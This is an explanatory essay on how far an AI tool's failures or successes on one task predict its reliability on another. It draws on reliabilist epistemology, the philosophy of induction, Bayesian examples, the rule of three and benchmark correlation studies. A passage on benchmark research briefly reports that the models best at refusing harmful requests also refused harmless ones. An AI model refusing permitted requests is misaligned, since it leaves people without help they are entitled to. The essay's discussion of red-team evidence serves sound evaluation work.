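# Judging AI tools by their failures: when a verdict carries over to another task or product, and how tools compare with human experts

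## What it means to call a tool or an expert reliable

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work, or whose doctors and lawyers use it, have to judge how far they can depend on it. Few have test results, so they go by failures they have seen or read about, often in another subject or product. Other people reply that human experts make mistakes too. Whether either argument is sound depends on success rates that the people arguing seldom mention.

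For example, a patient asks a chatbot about sick leave, and it cites a court decision that does not exist. A week later, her hospital tells her that an AI tool will help read her chest X-ray. She says that she has seen what AI does and that nobody should trust it with a scan. Her brother replies that doctors misread scans too.

The patient has made a transfer inference, using performance on one task or product to predict performance on another. In her case both the task and the product have changed. Her brother's reply compares a machine with a human, so it doesn't address her inference. Doctors do misread scans, but the tool might still be far worse or far better than they are, and the invented court decision might be good evidence about that or no evidence at all.

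Her experience with the chatbot is common. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, by the count of Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. This count can't show how often chatbots fail, because it leaves out the filings in which their citations were correct and the fabrications that no judge noticed. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. As use grows, the number of bad filings could rise while their share falls.

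### A success rate needs a class of cases

Reliability here means how often a tool or a person gets a given kind of task right under given conditions. It is the share of cases in a set that the tool or person gets right. That set is the reference class, and reliability can't be calculated without one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, defines reliability as a system's "ability to consistently perform its intended function". This definition works well for a tool with one function, such as reading chest X-rays, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which has thousands.

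Suppose a medical AI tool answers questions about drugs, summarises patient notes and reads X-rays, and that reviewers have checked 10,000 of its outputs at many hospitals. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Reference class | Cases checked | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Reading chest X-rays | 2,000 | 1,880 | 94% |
| Reading chest X-rays at this hospital | 200 | 160 | 80% |

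Each class is part of the one above it, so a misread scan at this hospital counts as a failure in all three. All three rates are true of the same tool, so a salesman can truthfully quote 94% and a critic 80%.

For a patient at this hospital the bottom row fits best, but it rests on few cases. Sampling error alone leaves the true rate anywhere from about 74% to 86%, whereas the figure for medicine is accurate to within a percentage point. Narrowing the class again, to scans from the portable scanner on the night shift, may leave only five. Narrowing it to the patient's own scan makes the rate either 0 or 100%, and nobody knows which until afterwards. This makes it hard to estimate one person's probability, a difficulty that Roth and Tolbert (2025) call the individual reference class problem in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They argue that making predictions about many individuals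 at once helps to mitigate it. If they are right, a hospital deciding about thousands of scans is in a better position than a patient asking about her own.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes two ways a tool can do worse at one hospital than at another. An image classifier may have learned a shortcut, an association with some non-medical detail in the training images, which people usually discover only when it starts to get images wrong. Or the cases may differ from the training data. A system that learned to recognise COVID-19 by cough, fever and loss of smell would get worse as the virus mutated and the symptoms changed. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore distinguish a system's disposition to give adequate outputs in its original context from its disposition to do so in a new one, and they want separate grounds for believing in each.

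*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) holds that an algorithm's reliability is its propensity to give true outputs in most cases, and that its record of past results is only part of this. For example, a perfect record on twenty easy scans is little evidence of how a tool will do on hard ones.

### The generality problem

Philosophers met the same difficulty in the theory of knowledge. Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, test this view on a simple case. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. What happened in her eyes and brain was a single event, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and hers belongs to any number of types: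 forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last type includes Smith because a window pane is solid, though people who do this are generally wrong. Each type has its own success rate, so a reliabilist must explain which rate decides whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman insist that the type used to judge reliability must follow from a principle. Without one, anyone can pick a type case by case to suit a verdict already reached, which they compare to explaining which horses win races by saying that the "suitable type" wins. This often happens in disputes about AI tools. After a failure, the critic chooses a class of cases in which failures are common, and the defender chooses a wider or narrower one.

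Everyday categories don't settle which type of process to assess, they argue, because there are too many and each is too coarse. A hasty glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. There are also several scientific categories to choose from, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. Using the narrowest type, which covers only processes with the same causes and the same resulting belief, makes things worse. They imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six to get its "tree number", and declares the tree an elm because the answer is nine. If only elms have that many notches, his numerology counts as perfectly reliable.

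Mark Heller had proposed that the conversation determines which type of process is being judged. Conee and Feldman grant that this can happen, as when a man lists three ways of starting his old car and then calls the one he has just used reliable. But they reply that most talk about what people know involves no such list, and they conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) surveys several answers that defenders have given. James Beebe identifies the procedure that produced the belief, then looks for the broadest class of its uses that can't be divided into groups with different success rates. "Medicine" fails that test in the table because separating out the chest X-rays changes the rate, and "reading chest X-rays" fails because the rate depends on the hospital. Almost any division of "AI" would change the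 rate too. Critics of Beebe object that the method either picks out no unique class or collapses reliability into truth. The second happens if people keep dividing with hindsight until every class holds only successes or only failures. Avoiding this in practice means dividing by features that people can know before they see whether the answer is right.

Erik Olsson relies instead on how ordinary people sort things. Nearly everyone asked to name an object chooses the same middle-level word, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Experiments suggest that people also converge when they describe how someone came to believe something. That may explain why people don't challenge the claim that "AI is unreliable", if "AI" is the everyday word for both chatbots and scan readers. But tools called by the same word can have different error rates.

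Alvin Goldman's reply is the most useful here. Geraldine shoots basketballs at her gym, and her friend Henry watches her sink more than 80% of her shots with roughly the same technique each time. Henry can't describe her technique in detail, but he can fairly conclude that it is reliable. Radiologists who have checked a tool against hundreds of their own scans are in Henry's position, even if nobody can explain how the tool works. Henry's evidence, however, comes only from watching Geraldine shoot at that hoop in that gym.

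Reliabilism may need one correct type for every belief, and may fail as a theory of justification if it can't supply one. Someone deciding whether to use a tool needs only a class that contains the task at hand, was fixed before the result was known, and includes enough checked cases to count. The problem is therefore less serious for the claim "AI is unreliable", which is incomplete until someone specifies the class. Anyone can check the claim "This chatbot, asked for court decisions without a search function, invents some of them", because it specifies one. "Doctors err too" is also incomplete, since it leaves out which doctors, on which scans, and how often. Whether a rate for one class is evidence about another depends on what the two tasks have in common.

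### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

A success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two tools are each right 80% of the time on the same ten tasks. One always solves the same eight and fails the other two, while the other solves each task in four attempts out of five. Users of the first tool can learn which two tasks not to give it. The second tool's failures can't be avoided that way because they occur on every task, though users may catch them by asking again.

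Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as several properties, including this one, consistency, and measure them separately from accuracy. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. The steady tool scores 1 and the erratic one 0.36. A tool that failed every task every time would also score 1, so consistency does not imply accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, general assistant work and airline customer service, with five runs per task. Consistency was low in all of them, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that when AI systems act on their own, most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic,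 and that counting all failures equally hides this difference.

A source is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of solving each, with 50% as the minimum. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, the average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. The stated chances were far too high to use as probabilities, but the model did solve a larger share of the problems it had rated higher. It solved 4 of the 17 rated at 75% or above and 5 of the other 70.

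High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and gave each a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Its main finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence is weak because the two models' scores are the same to three decimals (0.103). The human comparison is stronger evidence, though it rests on one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for the most accurate model, but had a nearly equal Brier score of 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than someone would by guessing at random and stating the probability that a random guess is right.

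### Model, product and version

In an argument, "the AI" can mean a model (the trained network), a product (the tool a company builds around a model with instructions, search and checks), or a version (either of these at a given date). The patient's chatbot and her hospital's scan reader are different products. They might run on the same model or have no component in common, and she can't tell which from the label "AI".

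The same model can perform differently in different settings. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the same GPT-5 network at three levels of reasoning effort and got Brier scores of 0.141 at the low level, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at the high level. Rabanser and colleagues ran their models in a single scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) for each set of tasks, and they warn that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results. Their findings therefore apply to models combined with particular software, which is also how customers use them.

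The date of a reliability judgment matters because success rates change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem for reliabilism, and gives the example that believing a weather forecast is a more reliable process now than it was twenty years ago. The version of ChatGPT that misled the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* dates from 2023, so that failure is evidence about that version. But newer tools are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the *ConfidenceBench* test, had the worst calibration of all 15 models.

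### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a source, and reliance is acting on what the source says. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people may distrust a system and still have to use it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show what people do with advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is different from always following a good tool.

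Suppose a tool judges whether a finding is present on 100 scans and is right on 94. A doctor who accepts every answer also gets 94 right. She has over-relied on the tool six times, which is automation bias if she followed it instead of checking. A warier colleague rejects all six errors but also rejects 14 correct answers. He gets 86 right, eight fewer than she does, so his patients are worse off overall.

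A tool's success rate is thus different from the success rate of a person using it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call the first computer reliability and the second human-computer reliability. In their example, a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may treat that as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable ones in another.

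They also argue that the higher the moral stakes, the more often a process must be right before anyone should call it reliable. Not every philosopher accepts that stakes bear on justification, but the practical point holds either way. A tool that is right nine times in ten may be accurate enough to suggest further reading but not nearly accurate enough to decide which patients go home.

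## What one failure shows about a different task

The patient's doubt about the scan changed both the product and the task. To look at the task alone, suppose she stays with the same chatbot. Last week it gave her an invented court decision, and tonight she wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The argument for distrusting its answer goes like this:

1. The chatbot failed at task A, finding a court decision.
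2. Task B, checking two drugs, draws on the same ability as A or shares its cause of failure.
3. The failure was typical of the chatbot.
4. The chatbot has not changed since.
5. Therefore it will probably fail at task B.

People who argue this way usually state only the first line and the last.

She can easily check whether the chatbot failed by searching the court's records. In other cases, the answer depends on who is judging. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one has occurred, since a judge can miss real failures and can mark acceptable answers as wrong. The facts in an email may be plainly right or wrong, but the right tone depends partly on what the user wanted, so someone who rejects a chatbot's email because it sounds stiff may not have seen a failure.

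A shared cause is plausible if she asks the chatbot for a journal article to support its drug advice. Without a search function, a language model writes references to both articles and court decisions by producing text that resembles the references in its training data. That cause is absent if she asks it to convert 0.4 grams to milligrams, because it doesn't need to recall any document. Her ibuprofen question falls in between. Many web pages discuss the combination, so the chatbot may well have learned the answer, but with a rarer drug it might produce something that only sounds right.

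A tool's failure is probably typical if it came in reply to a user's first ordinary question, but probably not if someone spent an evening trying trick questions until one worked. If the user then asks a different question in the same sitting, she is dealing with the same tool, but she may not be if the company turned on web search in between.

Even when all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises make a failure at B more likely, but it can still be unlikely.

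### How far one failure should move the estimate

Suppose that 80% of tools like this are sound and 20% are poor. Sound tools get 5% of answers wrong on both tasks, and poor tools get 30% wrong on both. Before she sees any of its answers, the patient should expect the tool to get 10% wrong on task B (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%).

Now the tool fails on one ordinary question about A. If 1,000 such tools each answered one question, 40 of the 800 sound ones and 60 of the 200 poor ones would fail. Poor tools account for 60 of those 100 failures, so the chance that hers is poor has risen from 20% to 60%. The error rate she should expect on B is now 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%.

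One failure has doubled the expected error rate on B, so she would be right to check the next answer more carefully, but the chatbot will still probably get it right. A second failure on A would raise the chance that the chatbot is poor to 90% and its expected error rate on B to 27.5%. No number of failures on A could raise that rate above 30%, because poor tools are wrong on B only 30% of the time. She could conclude that the chatbot will probably fail at B only if poor tools were wrong on B more than half the time.

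The calculation also assumes that a tool that is poor at A is poor at B. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, the failure still raises the chance that the tool is poor at finding court decisions to 60%, but the expected error rate on B stays at 10%. Usually nobody knows which assumption is right. Someone who considers them equally likely should expect an error rate of 15% on B, halfway between the two estimates. Measuring how strongly performance in the two domains is correlated could improve that estimate.

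A single failure refutes the claim that a tool never errs, and it can also be strong evidence against a claim that errors are extremely rare. If a company promises one error per million answers and a customer finds one in her first ten, either the promise is false or she has hit a 1-in-100,000 coincidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a related point about red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to misbehave. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of it. When such outputs are rare, even a large number of clean results is very weak evidence that the model is incapable of them.

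One failure isn't enough to estimate a tool's error rate, though. If a tool has answered only one question and got it wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

It is also common to have seen a failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure, assuming the tasks are independent. For a sound tool in the example, that probability is 36% for 20 tasks and 8% for 50. About 92% of people who give a sound tool 50 tasks will therefore see it fail, as will nearly everyone with a poor one. How soon a tool failed is better evidence of its quality than the fact that it failed.

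### How the failure came to light

The 60% figure assumes that the patient's question was effectively a random draw from the questions people ask. Many of the failures that people hear about were not found that way. A journalist might go through 5,000 of the chatbot's outputs and publish the worst. A sound tool would have made about 250 errors and a poor one about 1,500, so the journalist was certain to find one either way, and the published error is almost no evidence about which kind of tool produced it. Even a search of 100 outputs would find at least one error from a sound tool 99.4% of the time.

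Kaur's general principle is that the value of a search depends on the gap between how often it finds trouble in bad models and how often it finds trouble in good ones. If it succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, one result changes the odds that a model is bad by a factor of nine, but if it succeeds against 90% of both, the result doesn't change the odds. So a high success rate for the attackers doesn't show that a model is unsafe unless they have tried the same attack on models known to be safe. Kaur also warns that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run only one trial.

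It helps a great deal to know how many outputs were checked. Suppose someone checks 20 random answers and finds exactly one error. A poor tool would very rarely do that well, so the chance that this one is poor falls from 20% to under half a percent. The invented court decision counted heavily against the chatbot when it was the only answer checked, but together with 19 correct answers it forms a record that favours the chatbot. Kaur finds the same reversal in safety tests, where a single harmful output can be evidence for the safer hypothesis if a dangerous model would have produced several.

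| What the patient learns about task A | Chance the tool is poor | Expected error rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10% |
| One ordinary question, wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Two ordinary questions, both wrong | 90% | 27.5% |
| One ordinary question, right | 16% | 8.9% |
| At least one error somewhere in 100 answers | 20.1% | 10% |
| Exactly one error in 20 answers | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The last column assumes that a tool poor at A is also poor at B.

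Drug regulators have long worked with reports that lack a denominator. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects when they notice them, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using these reporting rates to judge how common a side effect is. The tally of court decisions about AI-fabricated material has the same limitation.

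Software engineers make a similar distinction between two kinds of testing, which Zhao compares to driving lessons and the driving test. In a lesson, the instructor picks the manoeuvres the learner finds hardest, to find and fix weaknesses, so counting the mistakes made in lessons would be a poor way to predict accidents. The test is meant to resemble real driving, because its aim is to decide whether the learner is good enough.

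Zhao's best example is Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A product with a long list of known bugs can therefore be more reliable than one with a short list. Two people running the same program can also have different failure rates, if one often does the thing that triggers a fault and the other never does.

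Published lists of AI failures have this problem on a larger scale because people use the tools so much. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites a 99.9441% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking on the company's internal safety tests. That still leaves more than 500 violations per million queries, enough to fill a long list. According to the paper, certain inputs also trigger some failures consistently. If the patient's tablets are such an input, she will regularly get an error that other people rarely see.

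Failures that someone went looking for still show what kind of error to check for. If the testers record how much more often they picked hard cases than users would meet them, a statistician can, as Zhao explains, give those cases less weight and estimate how often the tool would fail in ordinary use.

### Why some failures generalise and others do not

The hardest premise to judge is the shared cause. Philosophers have studied the general question of why some observations support a generalisation and others don't. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman notes that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to think other pieces do, but if one man in a lecture room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men there are too. Both inferences go from one case to the rest of its class, so their logical form can't explain why only the one about copper is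 good. Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible if its instances support it.

He then shows how serious the problem is with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first claim implies that the next emerald examined will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

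The chatbot's failures raise the same difficulty without any invented words. Whether it has made up one court decision or ten, the evidence fits both "it gets things wrong" and "it gets court decisions wrong and everything else right". These two claims differ only about other tasks, so more legal failures will not show which is true.

Goodman considers whether background knowledge can tell us when one case is evidence about others. We know, for example, that samples of one metal are usually alike in conductivity and that men in an audience usually differ in how many older brothers they have. Learning that all iron conducts electricity makes it more credible that all zirconium does, because both fall under the hypothesis that any single material is uniform in conductivity. It doesn't support the claim that everything on his desk conducts. But the hypothesis about materials must itself be projectible,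 which raises the same question again, and Goodman ends the lecture without answering it.

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that people have been wrong to look for a general formula that separates good inductions from bad ones, because each induction depends on facts about its own subject. Chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and conclude that all bismuth melts at 271°C, but nobody should conclude from a few samples that all wax melts at 91°C. Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even the rule about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in forms with different melting points.

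If Norton is right, the patient needs to know how the chatbot produces its answers, not how similar law and medicine are in general. If it writes both legal and drug answers from memory, the invented decision is a reason to worry about the drug advice. If it looks up drug interactions in a database maintained by pharmacists, most of that reason disappears. Like "wax", the word "AI" covers things with different make-ups, though particular failures may still have the same cause across them.

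This is hard to apply in practice. Norton holds that the relevant fact justifies an inference whether or not the person making the inference knows the fact, so the patient might be justified in distrusting the drug advice but have no way of telling that she was. Norton (2025), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, adds that an empiricist will look to experience for support for the background facts. Experience provides plenty of support for facts about chemical elements, but most people who use a chatbot have never had a chance to find out how it works.

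People generalise anyway, and psychologists have studied what they base their generalisations on. In the experiment that began this research, Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, told people that every animal of one species on an island had a new disease, and asked what proportion of each other species would have it too. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, reports that people generalised more readily between similar animals, for example from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears. They also generalised more from typical members of a category, so a disease of bluejays seemed more likely to affect other birds than a disease of geese did. It made no difference how typical the second species was. Rips's explanation is that people who know little about a property assume it is distributed like properties they know better.

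This is a sensible way to guess, but it could mislead people about AI. Most people probably picture a chatbot when they think of AI, which would make it the typical example of the category. They might then expect a scan reader to share a chatbot's failures more readily than they would expect a chatbot to share a scan reader's, even though the two tools have equally little in common whichever one they start from.

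People also consider how much a category varies when they generalise from one example. Heit describes a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues in which people heard that one sample of an imaginary substance, floridium, conducted electricity, and that one member of an imaginary tribe was obese. They were willing to generalise to most or all floridium but not to the rest of the tribe. Similarly, anyone who thinks of AI as uniform will judge all of it from one example.

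Several failures can support a broader conclusion than one can, especially if they are varied. In the similarity-coverage model of Osherson and colleagues (1990), which *A Relevance Theory of Induction* counts among the most influential models of induction, an argument is stronger when the known cases are more similar to the new one and when they better cover the smallest category that includes them all and the new case. Mistakes about a court decision, a train timetable and a recipe cover "questions people ask a chatbot" much better than three mistakes about court decisions do. The varied mistakes suggest a cause that the three subjects share, whereas a weakness in law would explain the three legal ones.

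Similarity can be shallow or deep. Gelman and Markman, whose work Heit also reviews, tested children with a blackbird, a bat and a flamingo. The blackbird looks more like the bat, but children as young as four expected the blackbird to share unfamiliar internal properties with the flamingo, because both are birds. Adults judging a chatbot have a harder task. Its answers to a legal question and a drug question look alike and sound equally confident, but nothing on the screen shows whether the chatbot produced them in the same way.

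### One success, and the newspaper argument

People also infer general competence from one impressive success. This inference needs the same premises, and in the worked example it is much weaker than the inference from a failure. It takes about six right answers to offset one wrong one. One right answer about A lowers the expected error rate on B only from 10% to 8.9%, because sound and poor tools both get most questions right.

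A success on a hard task can count for more. If sound tools solve a certain problem 40% of the time and poor ones only 1%, a single solution brings the chance that the tool is poor below 1%. But the problem has to separate good tools from bad ones, and a problem that people find hard may not do that. Successes can also be cherry-picked. With a 1% success rate, a poor tool that gets 1,000 tries is almost certain to solve the problem at least once, so a company's chosen demonstration may be no better as evidence than a critic's chosen blunder.

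Even a long run of successes at one task proves nothing by itself about another. Kaur shows that a test with no failures on one set of cases places no upper limit on the failure rate in another set, unless some assumption links the two, because all the failures might lie among cases that the test rarely includes but users often bring. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur had no data on those.

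In a speech, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) argued that newspaper readers forget failures too easily. He described a reader who sees that a journalist has confused cause and effect in an article on a subject the reader knows well, then turns to the foreign news and reads it as if it were more accurate. Crichton named this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and, he joked, a famous name would make it sound more important. He said at the start of the speech that he would offer no factual support for anything in it, so the effect is an argument rather than a finding.

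Much of the argument is sound. The reader didn't go looking for a bad article, he knows enough to judge it, and in Crichton's telling he has seen many like it. The same editors are responsible for the other pages. But the cause of the errors is uncertain. If the physics stories are bad because nobody at the paper has studied physics, a correspondent who has lived in the Middle East for ten years may still report accurately from there. The foreign news will suffer too, though, if the cause is that reporters get two hours per story and nobody checks the result.

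Crichton blurs this difference when he cites the courtroom maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). He says that people soon discount everything they hear from someone who consistently lies or exaggerates. A liar can have the same motive to lie about every subject, so a witness who lied about where he was may also lie about what he saw. But ignorance is often confined to one subject, and a witness who misjudged the speed of a car may still be right about its colour.

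He also concludes too much when he says that the rest of the paper almost certainly isn't worth reading. Near the end of his own speech, he wrongly says that in a double-blind study four separate research teams must never meet. The term means that neither the patients nor the researchers dealing with them know who is getting the drug. A reader who runs clinical trials and follows Crichton's rule would have to disregard the rest of the speech, including the part about Gell-Mann amnesia.

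The newspaper argument is stronger for a chatbot in one way, because the same model may write every answer. A doctor who catches a chatbot inventing a dosage guideline has reason to check its account of tenancy law, since it could invent a statute in the same way. But if the chatbot merely didn't know about a guideline that came out last week, the doctor has no reason on that account to doubt what it writes about a law that hasn't changed in thirty years.

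### Testing the second task directly

Reasoning from A to B is a substitute for trying the tool on B. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists ask the chatbot *n* drug questions and every answer is right. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*. Sixty correct answers rule out error rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. One wrong answer among the 60 would raise the bound to just under 8%.

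Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a treatment has none. The result is an upper limit rather than an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using it to assign frequencies can make a side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, 60 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of 5% or 0.1%.

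A few results on the task itself can outweigh a failure on another task. In the worked example, the failure on A raised the expected error rate on B to 20%. Five right answers on B would lower it to 11%, and ten to 6.7%, which is lower than before the failure.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, and often they aren't. If the pharmacists write six questions and reword each one ten times, they get 60 answers but much less evidence than 60 unrelated questions would give. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of related cases and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the 60 answers count as about 32 independent ones, and the bound rises from 5% to roughly 9.5%. If the ten versions of each question always succeed or fail together,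 the 60 answers count as six.

Kaur's real example is the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. This doesn't show what share of all the responses were harmful, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

The test cases also have to resemble the questions people will ask. Zhao uses "operational profile" to mean the mix of requests a user sends and how often each comes up. Sixty questions about common painkillers are weak evidence of how a tool will handle a cancer ward's drugs. The pharmacists also have to notice the errors. If they catch only four in five, finding no errors in 60 answers rules out true error rates above about 6%, rather than the 5% it would rule out if they caught every error.

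The number of cases needed for direct testing rises quickly as the error gets rarer. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, which a hospital can manage. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and above 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. For a fatal drug combination that the chatbot gets wrong once in 100,000 answers, testers would need about 300,000 cases. Kaur argues that past some point testers should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on another kind of evidence.

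## How far AI performance in one domain predicts another

One invented court decision should worry the patient more about drug advice if tools that are poor at legal research are also poor at checking drugs. Researchers can test whether such weaknesses go together because they have run hundreds of models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If models that do badly on one benchmark usually do badly on the others, a weakness in law makes a weakness in medicine more likely.

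### Models' scores rise and fall together

The research group Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. For each pair, it ranked the models on both benchmarks and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. This rank correlation is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

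If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks means that the model that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other about 77% of the time. The figure is about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's lead over another on a coding test predicts a lead in mathematics almost as well as it predicts a lead on a different coding test. Some of these comparisons include as few as five models, so the individual correlations are rough.

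Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. But two benchmarks of the same safety property, such as bias, often ranked the models in quite different orders, so which chatbot is "safer" can depend on the test. The models that were best at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

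They also found that benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, and in one comparison a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Some of the correlation between benchmarks may therefore come from a shared format, and that part would not extend to questions that patients ask.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability contributed to all their scores. Factor analysis, the method that grew from this idea, treats each score as the sum of two parts. One is a hidden quantity that the tests share, called a factor, multiplied by the test's "loading" on it. The other is specific to that test. If the tests shared only one factor, the correlation between any two would be the product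 of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.72. The analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations, and adds more factors if one can't reproduce the correlations well.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, meaning the differences between models that the benchmarks share. A standard comparison with random data supported keeping only the first factor.

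A single strong factor doesn't prove a single ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve all of them at once. Good scores in law and coding would then show that the developer worked on law and coding, and the model could still do badly at an untested task that the developer neglected.

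The essay's evidence comes from principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores, called components, that capture the most variance between models. The first component weighted all the main benchmarks positively and captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tasks that a model carries out in many steps on a computer, and negative weight to vision and hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding of this kind, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The essay treats this as a little evidence for the contingent world, which seems right given that it rests on one company and a borderline result.

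Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a test of writing code, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. This is weak evidence that coding and knowledge are independent, because only nine models had scores on all six tests he compared. Early models also have no scores on MMLU-Pro, which is newer, so the comparison leaves out the wide gap between old and new models that raises other correlations.

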